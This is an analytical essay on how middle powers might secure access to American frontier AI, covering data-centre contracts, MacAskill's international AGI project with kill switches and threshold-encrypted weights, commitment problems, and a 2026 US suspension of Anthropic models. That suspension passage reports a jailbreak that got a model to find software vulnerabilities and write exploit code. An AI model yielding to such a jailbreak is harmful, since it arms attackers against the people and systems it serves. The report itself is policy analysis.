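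The government has to deliver first, by granting the permits and reserving a grid connection for a site that would consume about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if it ran continuously. The developer's promise only matters years later, when the halls are full of chips. The government can reduce this gap by releasing the power in stages, say 200 megawatts at a time, and connecting the next stage only if the developer has kept its commitments. Someone also has to bear the risk that the site never opens, or that an enemy destroys it. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain soon after the war in the Gulf began.

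Ownership determines who controls the site after a dispute. If the developer owns everything, the host has tax revenue, some jobs and a promise of access. If a domestic company owns the buildings and leases most of the space, it can look for another tenant if the developer breaks the contract. But it has to raise the capital, which for a site of this size runs to tens of billions of dollars once chips are included. A common compromise would be for the host to own the land, buildings and power supply while the developer owns the chips. After a dispute, the host might then be left with a very expensive building and no chips.

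A locally owned data centre is still subject to American jurisdiction, because US export law applies to the chips wherever they are. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation when their use changes. If the owner of our data centre later wanted to rent a large part of it to a Chinese company, it would have to ask BIS, even if the owner, the building and the electricity were all European. The supplier must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Host-country law still governs the power supply, the staff and the protection of personal data.

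The contract needs to define the reserved fifth, 200 megawatts, carefully. A reservation of a fixed number of chips loses value as newer chips arrive, while a reservation of megawatts preserves the host's share of the site only as long as the owner refits that part along with the rest. The contract must also settle who gets the capacity in a shortage, when both the host and the developer will want it. Reserved capacity doesn't guarantee access to a frontier model, but the country could still use the 200 megawatts to run open-weight models on a large scale, which makes the reservation useful insurance in its own right.

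The effect of the access clause depends largely on how it defines "best models". A definition limited to models on general sale would have excluded Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But the developer will probably refuse to include every model it has, since some unreleased ones are still in testing and may be dangerous. A workable compromise is to give the host's government and critical industries each model on the same day, at the same price and under the same security conditions as comparable American customers. The clause should also rule out a slower or weaker service under the same product name.

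Finally, the US government may forbid the service. An American developer will obey its own government, and its lawyers will want a clause that excuses it from liability when it does. A private contract can therefore protect the host if the developer changes its mind, but it can only limit the damage from an export order. It could keep the host's share of the chips in place for use with other models, suspend the developer's cheap electricity for as long as the ban lasts, and let the host government recover what it spent on the grid connection. Only the US government can promise not to issue the order, so the host would also want an agreement between governments, though that promise might not hold.

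### Leicht's division of labour

Anton Leicht thinks contracts of this kind should be part of a broader arrangement in which allies stop duplicating each other's work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast on AI, he describes the goal as supply-chain integration across the whole alliance. The US and the middle powers would each do what they are good at and combine the results. He doesn't expect this to happen by itself, because many pressures push governments towards worse outcomes.

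His 2026 essay *Alliance Engine* applies the idea to industry. As the economist Cristina Caffarra summarises it, Leicht concedes that "industrial AI" is a favourite phrase of uninspired national strategies, but defends a version in which America builds the models and Europe supplies the factories. His reasoning follows David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries both gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best. Europe would have to spend enormous sums to produce a second-rate frontier model. But it already has machine builders, chemical plants and pharmaceutical companies with knowledge that American developers lack, and better AI would make these businesses more productive.

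The division of labour is also supposed to make access safer. In his 2025 essay, Leicht argues that if the great powers withhold their best systems, a middle power will need a patron, and must be both indispensable and trustworthy to get one. It becomes indispensable by embedding itself so deeply in the patron's supply chain that cutting it off would do the patron too much harm. It shows that it is trustworthy by enforcing export controls, securing its data centres and protecting model weights from theft. Leicht compares this arrangement to those of the Five Eyes intelligence partners and the NATO allies that host nuclear weapons, which receive sensitive technology under strict safeguards. Countries that are neither indispensable nor trustworthy risk being left with outdated tools.

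Some countries can play this role more easily than others. Tom Reed, interviewing Leicht for 80,000 Hours, says the path is fairly clear for Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and asks what everyone else should do. Leicht answers that the right steps differ by country. Chatham House suggests that each government audit its supply chain and concentrate on one or two niches. It adds that governments must be able to block foreign takeovers of firms in those niches, and regrets that Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014.

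### Informed dependence

Chatham House agrees that aligning with a superpower can be the most rational choice, particularly for a country with serious security threats or little technical capacity, but it is more open than most advocates about the drawbacks. A junior partner can do little when its patron's priorities change. It may have to adopt the patron's standards even where its own voters object, and it loses access to the rival bloc's technology and markets. Chatham House describes alignment as a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access over the long term.

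A country that makes this bet should choose what they call "informed dependence". Where it can, it should get a bilateral agreement that states each side's obligations, guarantees access, protects its data and specifies when either side may suspend it. It should keep enough engineers at home to integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign systems, and make sure it can leave if the terms get worse.

Existing deals fall well short of these terms. Pax Silica doesn't guarantee access or set conditions for suspending it. The British memorandum doesn't either, which is why a disagreement about food could hold up work on quantum computing. The UAE has precise terms for chips, but they are in an American regulation that the UAE cannot amend. A middle power that wants informed dependence would be asking for something Washington has not yet publicly given anyone.

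### Caffarra's objection

In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) rejects the whole approach. She agrees with Leicht that Europe's wealth lies in its industrial skills and data, and that AI could add a great deal to them, but she asks whose AI it should be and whose infrastructure it should run on. She thinks the division of labour would turn European industry into a captive customer.

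Caffarra is partly worried about data. To be useful inside a manufacturer, a model needs to read almost everything, including production processes, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices, margins and internal correspondence, and it would do so on an American cloud company's computers. She reports that advocates say the system would run locally and send no data back to California, but she asks why anyone should believe this.

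Keeping data local, as the advocates propose, is technically possible. A company can run a model on machines it controls and monitor what leaves the building. But the developer then has to put its most valuable secret, the model's weights, on someone else's premises, which is just what American security officials worry about. Specialised hardware can hide the weights from the customer and the data from the developer, though both have to trust the hardware's maker. For the most sensitive factories, a government could make such a set-up a condition of the deal. Without it, customers have only the supplier's word that their data stays local.

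Caffarra's economic argument is stronger still, and it would hold even if no data leaked. The gains from a partnership go mainly to the side with more bargaining power, which comes from having a good alternative. Suppose a frontier model is worth €100 million a year to a machine builder, and an open-weight model would be worth €70 million. If the two sides split the extra €30 million equally, the machine builder keeps €85 million and the developer gets €15 million. Some years later, the firm has rebuilt its operations around the frontier model, and the open model is worth only €20 million to it after switching costs. If they split the difference equally again, the firm keeps €60 million and the developer gets €40 million. Although the technology is the same, the firm now gets €10 million a year less than if it had chosen the open model at the start.

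Caffarra doesn't expect any contract to prevent this, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are "almost never enforceable". She recalls that European businesses came to depend on American search engines and app stores, assuming the platforms needed them and would treat them fairly. She overstates the weakness of contracts, since companies enforce supply agreements all the time. Her stronger point is that nobody can write a contract in 2026 that covers what AI will do in 2036. The comparison with app stores is also limited, because two companies control nearly all of that market, while several developers currently sell frontier models. A large manufacturer can use two of them at once or demand a low fixed price before it commits.

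Leicht's earlier work partly answers this, arguing that refusing integration can also hurt a country if the frontier moves on and only countries the patron favours may use it. But his advice is about countries, while Caffarra's warning is about individual firms. A country may become indispensable to the US because its machine builders are the best in the world, but each builder negotiates alone. It may give up its data and its alternatives for a discount that benefits the firm but weakens the country's position. A government that wants the division of labour would need to set common terms for its industry, such as portable data and at least two interchangeable suppliers.

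Caffarra's route also involves dependence. She points to open-weight models that have narrowed the gap and that European firms already use, but the best of them come largely from China, and they would run mostly on American chips. Maintaining one alongside the American system would cost a manufacturer money every year but preserve its bargaining power. In the example above, the firm should be willing to pay up to €25 million a year for this, because it would then keep €85 million instead of €60 million.

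## What would membership of a US-led superintelligence project look like?

A customer like Caffarra's machine builder is safe only as long as it can leave. Members of a joint project would give up much of that freedom by agreeing not to build rival systems, and would rely on votes and ownership for protection instead. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, gives a detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but expects many of his specifics to be wrong. He wanted governments to have a worked-out design in case political opinion suddenly changed.

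### MacAskill's design

MacAskill proposes an organisation of governments that would build AGI, and then superintelligence, with as close to a monopoly as it can get. Five of its nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four would be the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. He leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join later. France and the EU would not be founders, but they could buy in.

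The US would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, or less than 2 per cent each on an even split. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. The project would hire one or more existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the eight founders other than the US would together owe $150 billion for a run of that size.

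Members also agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approves and can check that the model won't meaningfully automate AI research. A country that stays out is in good standing if it respects the same limit and doesn't attack members. It can use the models that the project opens to outsiders, trade in AI products, and receive a small share of the profits. Members also promise not to use AI to violate that country's sovereignty. Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. Only members have a right to buy frontier chips, so a middle power that declined to join might be unable to build much AI of its own.

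The US could settle most questions alone, since they need only a simple majority of votes, which it would hold. Major decisions, such as choosing the developer, releasing a model, or setting the basic rules for how the AI behaves, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. For example, if the US wanted an AI loyal to the American president, it would need five other founders to agree.

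The founders' agreement is a much better safeguard than the two-thirds vote. Companies' shares carry no votes, and presumably unsold shares don't either. Before the project sells any of the 23 per cent, at most 77 per cent of the equity can vote, so the US's 52 per cent would give it at least 67.5 per cent of the votes, a two-thirds majority on its own. Yet the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, without the founders' agreement. An ally negotiating from this draft should insist on restoring that requirement.

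MacAskill also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches. The project would encrypt its models' weights so that at least six founding countries would have to act together to unlock them. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is a large number and the project picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is that number. Each founding country receives a different point on the polynomial. Any six points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, but five points reveal nothing about the key.

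This protects a model in storage. But a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the data centres would be in the US. A government that seized them might get a working model unless an ally used the kill switch first. MacAskill suspects that Washington wouldn't accept such switches. His milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

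### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill modelled his plan on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the US shared a technology it could have deployed alone. In the early 1960s the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and more influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would mainly have served rich countries. No ally had pressed it to share. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they couldn't, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The interim agreement was ready in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that started the process.

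Negotiators set each country's share by its expected telephone traffic. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the US 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. Later members could take up to 17 per cent in total, which would reduce everyone else's share proportionally. The US share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

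Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the US also needed some European support. But if members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain matters, such as a budget or a launch, the additional points required fell to 8.5, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. Forethought notes that, in practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

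The allies accepted American control at the start in return for a promise of new negotiations. The US lead in technology then shrank, as everyone had expected. Under the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, each member's share depended on its actual use of the satellites. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) also barred any governor on the board from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors, however few votes they held. The US therefore needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a proposal.

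COMSAT, the private company that represented the US, also lost its position as Intelsat's manager. By the mid-1990s, COMSAT's share of Intelsat had fallen to 19 per cent, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The US still had a great deal of influence over Intelsat from outside its board. Shortly before Intelsat privatised in 2001, a US Senate bill proposed denying it direct access to the American market until it did so.

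### Where the comparison fails

Delaying the permanent terms could hurt the allies in an AI project. MacAskill's treaty, like Intelsat's first agreement, would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The US's allies in Intelsat gained by waiting because they were catching up. But if AGI speeds up its own improvement, the US may be further ahead at the second negotiation than at the first, and may no longer need Dutch lithography machines or Japanese money. Forethought acknowledges that a growing lead would make the US less willing to trade away its later influence. Allies should therefore try to secure permanent rights in the first treaty, while the US still depends on them, even if that slows the negotiations.

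The US also needed foreign partners to make a satellite network useful, because other countries had to build or permit ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. AGI, however, would be valuable to the US even if no ally took part. But the US built its satellites without foreign technology, while its AI companies depend on ASML in the Netherlands and the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan. Middle powers with a place in that supply chain have more to bargain with than Europe had in 1964.

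Military secrecy is a harder problem. Intelsat's members could use inventions from the shared work without paying royalties, but the UK Treaty Series text excludes those related to launchers, which can also carry nuclear warheads. With AGI, the commercial product and the sensitive technology are largely the same thing. Under an arrangement suggested in an online comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, members might share only some information and receive encrypted fragments of the weights, so they would part-own a system they couldn't examine.

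### What a benefit guarantee could promise

The EU commenter whose dilemma opened this debate wanted a guarantee of "equal benefits" but did not ask for any votes. Such a guarantee could cover several different things.

| Promise | What the country gets | How it could disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | The same models as American users, at the same price | Slow service, or too little capacity |
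| Reserved compute | Chips set aside for its use | The chips age, or the US permits only some uses |
| Income or equity | Money, even if its own firms use AI badly | Low profits, or accounting that hides them |
| Technology transfer | Weights, algorithms or data that it can keep | The US holds back the best systems |
| Defensive capabilities | Protection against cyberattacks, missiles or engineered diseases | Only the US can update or operate them |

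*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, lists many ways the US could adjust other countries' access. It could share narrow models instead of general ones, monitor how foreigners use the models, limit the models' speed, or offer systems one to three generations behind the best. If each generation takes six months, a model two generations behind lags by a year. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, that model can handle tasks only one-eighth as long as the best model can. A government that accepts "access to American AI" without specifying the generation is therefore guaranteed very little.

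Equity protects a member from high prices best when its share of ownership matches its share of use. Suppose the project has revenue of $1 trillion a year and costs of $400 billion, and Europe pays $200 billion of that revenue. If Europe owns 20 per cent of the project, it gets back $120 billion of the $600 billion profit, so its net payment is $80 billion, which is 20 per cent of the costs. If it owns 5 per cent, it gets back $30 billion, and the other $90 billion goes from European users to the other owners each year. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, ownership shares followed use, so high prices could not enrich some members at the expense of others for long. The shares in MacAskill's proposal don't follow use, so an ally that used the system heavily would also need a cap on prices.

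*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Access through an American company's servers is a benefit, because the company can switch it off. A copy of the weights gives the receiver power, as do votes that can block a decision. An invitation to advise on alignment is closer to a benefit. The distinction is fuzzy, since a large, irrevocable income would also make a country more powerful.

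If the US shared only the benefits, a middle power could become very rich and still have no say over how the US uses superintelligence, including against that country. MacAskill's plan also shares power. Besides receiving 15 per cent of the profits, the allies could block changes to the AI's basic rules, and each founder would hold part of the key. For a small founder, these rights might well be worth more than its dividends.

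### Equal by what measure?

The meaning of "equal benefits" depends on the formula chosen for dividing the gains. The EU has about 450 million people and the US about 340 million, so an equal division per head would give the EU 57 per cent. A division by compute contributed would give it about 6 per cent, if the EU contributed roughly 5 per cent of the world total and the US 80 per cent. The EU's share would still be about 6 per cent if the US figure were three-quarters.

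Under MacAskill's plan, the EU would own about 4.7 per cent of the project and the US slightly over 52 per cent. This assumes that the allied founders, including Germany and the Netherlands, split their 15 per cent equally, and that every country in the world, including all 27 EU members, qualifies for a share of the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing. Half of that 10 per cent is divided equally among countries and half by population.

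| Rule | EU's part of what the EU and US receive together |
|---|---|
| Equal per head | 57% |
| Half by population, half by compute | 31% |
| By compute contributed | 6% |
| MacAskill's plan, if EU countries buy no further shares | 8% |
| MacAskill's plan, if they buy the whole 23% on offer | 35% |

Without further purchases, there would be almost fifteen times as much equity per American as per EU citizen. MacAskill admits that his group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends the American majority as a concession needed to get the US to join.

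Each formula would also raise its own disputes. Dividing the gains by compute would reward whoever builds data centres before the talks, and the parties would have to decide whether an American company's site in Norway counts as a European contribution. Dividing them per head would require agreement on whom to include. If the gains were shared equally among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, the EU would get 5.5 per cent and the US 4 per cent. A European negotiator who argued for equal shares on the grounds of human equality would have trouble justifying why only people in the Atlantic allies should receive them.

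An American government is unlikely to accept only 43 per cent of the gains from systems that American companies mostly built. It might well agree to give Europeans the same access per head as Americans, since that costs much less than sharing the profits. But with only 6 per cent of the capacity to run the model, Europeans would not benefit equally even if they had an equal right to use it.

### Why would Washington agree?

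The US might share benefits in exchange for safety commitments. *Sharing the AI Windfall* summarises Cullen O'Keefe's proposal in *Chips for Peace* for a coalition, probably led by the US, whose members regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. In return, they receive benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". Such an exchange favours countries that could otherwise do some damage. France could offer to restrain its AI company Mistral, for example, whereas Portugal has little to give up. A middle power that had abandoned frontier AI years earlier might therefore be offered nothing for its restraint.

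Sharing could also secure an American lead. If allies supply the US first and enforce controls on its rivals, a US-led project can slow down at dangerous moments and test for longer without losing its lead. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests giving key suppliers money and stronger military protection in return. On this reasoning, the Netherlands and Japan would do well, but a country outside the supply chain would have little claim to these benefits.

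Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a broader political reason in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would use its control of the chip supply chain to gain a decisive advantage in AI, including military superiority. It would then offer the benefits to a widening group of countries that support its strategy, until its rivals found it better to join than to compete. Even a country without chips or laboratories could contribute, because its support would make the coalition larger. But Amodei describes a strategy without voting rules, and a country that joins for the benefits could have as little say as a customer. The physicist Max Tegmark objects that winning such a race is no victory if nobody can control the resulting AI.

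MacAskill adds that allies could share the costs and supply researchers, and that American scientists might be more willing to work for an international project than for their own government. Cost-sharing is the weakest of these arguments as long as American companies can raise the money themselves. Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment or close their markets. MacAskill considers many of these threats far-fetched today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and could leave them powerless.

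His argument therefore depends on what American leaders believe. If they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, a treaty with kill switches will look absurd to them. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they may offer a lot in return for allied help. MacAskill thinks the project is more likely if leaders hold the second view, but that they are more likely to hold the first. He doesn't resolve the difficulty that leaders who expect an intelligence explosion have the strongest reason to want allies but also the strongest reason to keep the result for themselves.

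### Obstacles, and whether anyone has offered

Bringing in more governments means more bureaucracy and more places where spies could steal the weights. MacAskill lists both problems, and adds that a central project could innovate less than competing companies and make it easier to abuse power. He has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. In that case, the world would have less need for a monopoly.

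In practice, there is also no US government superintelligence project for a middle power to join. In 1964 the government controlled the rockets, and Congress had created COMSAT by law. Today private companies own the leading models and most of the chips, so the government would first have to buy, commandeer or contract for what it proposed to share.

No government appears to have publicly offered anything like this membership. The UAE's chip privileges and the Pax Silica working groups don't include equity in a joint project, votes on how developers train or release models, or a share of the weights. Governments can already buy part of what MacAskill describes without a treaty, since a sovereign wealth fund that invests in OpenAI or Anthropic gets a claim on future profits. The fund would earn income if superintelligence made its owners rich, but its government would gain no additional right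 to use the system.

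## Would the leading nation keep its promise?

Suppose Washington did offer its allies membership on good terms. The allies would contribute chip-making equipment, money and data centre sites early. The US would deliver most of its side of the deal later, once superintelligence existed and it needed the allies less. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, where a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later be able to gain by breaking it.

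### Why a sincere promise can fail

The classic account is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which explains why rational governments fight. War is costly, so there should nearly always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. One of Fearon's answers is that neither side can rely on the other to keep the settlement, since no higher authority will enforce it.

In his model, a rising state and a declining one divide the same stakes again in every period. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁, and from the next period on with a higher probability, p₂. It can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will demand the most that its rival will concede without a fight. Both sides can see this coming. If the declining state expects to lose enough later, it does better to attack now, even if the other side offers it everything for the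 first period. This happens when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one.

Each state in this model understands the other's motives perfectly, and both want to avoid the damage of war. The declining state attacks because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be invaded. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Its leaders might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew that Austria would have to give way to a stronger Russia, so the promise wasn't worth making. A European government could likewise trust every official in Washington and still doubt that the US would share the benefits of superintelligence ten years from now.

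Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains coups, civil wars and other cases in which one side can use its power now, at some loss, to lock in part of the gains. Middle powers are not going to attack the US, but one could lock in gains by keeping its chip equipment for itself, selling it elsewhere or building its own AI. Powell found that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the difference between what there is to divide and the total the two sides could secure separately.

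Suppose the US and an ally could together produce benefits worth 100. Today the US could secure 60 alone and the ally 15, so the surplus is 25. If the US will be able to secure 80 alone after the next breakthrough, it can still credibly promise the ally up to 20, and the ally joins. If the US will be able to secure 90, it can't credibly promise more than 10, because it would abandon any deal that left it with less than 90. The ally then does better alone, and the surplus is lost. The US could still get the ally to join by giving it at least 5 at the start. A country that joins should therefore want as much as possible up front, in a form it can keep.

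The speed of the shift in power matters as much as its size. If American power grew slowly, the two sides could adjust their terms at each step, but superintelligence might make it grow too fast for that. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that no coalition can constrain it. Governments keep treaties partly because breaking them would lose them trade and military partners. A country with such a lead could do without those partners.

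A promise holds only while the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and superintelligence could increase the gain and reduce the loss. However, a US that had become a hundred times richer could easily afford to share AI with its allies, and its companies would still want customers. Fearon and Powell also mostly treat a state as a single calculating actor, whereas American firms, courts and voters might object to cheating an ally. These considerations make a promise of access or income more believable than a promise of votes or vetoes, because greater wealth doesn't make a government more willing to let foreigners overrule it.

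### A deal before the outcome is known

The best time to make a deal is while nobody knows who will win. A country with a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence first and taking all the gains would be better off with a guaranteed 20 per cent of them, because the first fifth pays for what its people need most and the rest adds less. A rival with the other 80 per cent chance should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent for the same reason. Once the rival has won, it has no risk to insure against and no selfish reason to give up a fifth of the gains.

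Many possible splits can leave both sides better off than competing for everything. Suppose the value of a share rises with its square root. A 20 per cent chance of everything is worth as much as a sure 4 per cent, since √0.04 = 0.2, and the favourite, with an 80 per cent chance, would settle for 64 per cent. Both sides therefore gain from any split that gives the weaker side between 4 and 36 per cent. A deal can still be possible if both sides are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each needs 49 per cent, which just leaves room for a deal. At 75 per cent, each needs 56 per cent, and no deal is possible. Such disagreements about the odds are quite likely with AI because, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms it runs.

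The argument works better for wealth than for power. A country may live very well on a fifth of the world's income, but it may be unable to defend itself against a neighbour if it has only a fifth of the world's military strength.

It also fits the US and China better than it fits a middle power, which has no 20 per cent chance to trade if it builds no frontier AI. A middle power does have some influence on other countries' chances. Forethought bases its advice on this influence, arguing that it is unclear who will develop superintelligence first and that the US needs its allies to beat China. Suppose the US has a 60 per cent chance of winning alone and a 75 per cent chance with allied help. Even if it cared only about its expected share, it could give the allies up to 20 per cent of the gains without being worse off, because 80 per cent of 75 is 60. But once the US has won, it gains nothing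 more from the help they gave.

So an early deal can get allies a better promise, but the US would still have to keep it once the uncertainty has gone. Whether it would do so depends partly on how its government behaves when access for foreigners becomes inconvenient, and there is some recent evidence on that.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department three days later required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality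 in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, while its older models stayed available.

The quarrel was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. In the letter, quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger of use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

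The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained under the controls. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

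OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the norm because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including "global partners".

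The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. More or less in exchange, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists commitments to give the government earlier access to future models, along with dedicated staff and computing power for tests. Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad.

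### What the episode says about power and motive

The order's legal basis was plausible but shaky. The government appears to have relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the licence requirement for Anthropic as covering exports, re-exports and transfers within a country to any foreign person in the world.

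Export law may not cover the use of a model over the internet, because the customer never receives the model. Rozenshtein thinks the law clearly covers the weights but doubts that it covers remote use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions whether giving somebody access to a model counts as a "release" of it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January that would extend the law to remote access to controlled technology. The controls ended within three weeks, before the courts could settle the question.

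A foreign government can take little comfort from these doubts, because Anthropic thought the order was wrong and still obeyed it within hours. Axios reports that losing the two models harmed allies' cyber defences, although no ally was a party to the dispute. In practice, one cabinet member could cut off every ally with a letter, whatever a judge might have decided a year later.

The government's motive is harder to establish. It gave security reasons, but it had also been feuding with Anthropic since the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At first, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, which made the order look like punishment. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that explanation, because a source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like"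 capability. The government may have had both motives in Anthropic's case.

The allies lost access because of a dispute between an American company and its own government, and none of these reports describes an attempt to get something out of them. The loss of access is a bad sign for anyone who needs reliable service, but weak evidence about the commitment problem, in which the stronger side breaks its word because it profits from doing so.

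The quick reversal is weak evidence too. Washington had good reasons to end the ban, because Americans had lost the models as well and, as Rozenshtein observed, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The next order may draw fewer complaints from American voters and companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider controls that check the nationality of AI users. Once such checks work, the government can cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. An interruption of under three weeks is also very little evidence of how Washington would act if it expected to gain permanently.

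### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain's nuclear partnership with the US tested a similar promise over fifteen years. In 1941 British scientists were ahead in showing that an atomic bomb was feasible. President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort, but the British were lukewarm. By the summer of 1942 the American programme was overtaking theirs, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset". In early 1943 the Americans sharply restricted what they shared.

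Churchill and Roosevelt repaired the partnership with the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to third parties without each other's consent. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain should have after the war. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan unless they ended it jointly.

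Roosevelt's promise to Britain lasted less than two years. He died in April 1945, and in August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to share nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. The timing fits the theory well, because the US now had the bomb and no longer needed British scientists. But most members of Congress had never heard of the secret wartime agreements, and the discovery of a Soviet spy among the British scientists in Canada had alarmed them. Some might have voted differently if they had known about the promise.

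Britain still had a claim to part of the Belgian Congo's uranium, which the Americans wanted. In January 1948 it gave up most of that uranium for the next two years, along with its right to be consulted before the US used the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of technical information. This was a poor bargain for Britain, and its claim to a scarce material was not enough to restore the partnership.

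By then the British government had decided to build its own bomb. It tested one in 1952 and a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958, Congress amended the law to permit sharing with allies that had made "substantial progress" in nuclear weapons, a standard only Britain met. The two governments signed an agreement that month that restored much of the old exchange and is still in force.

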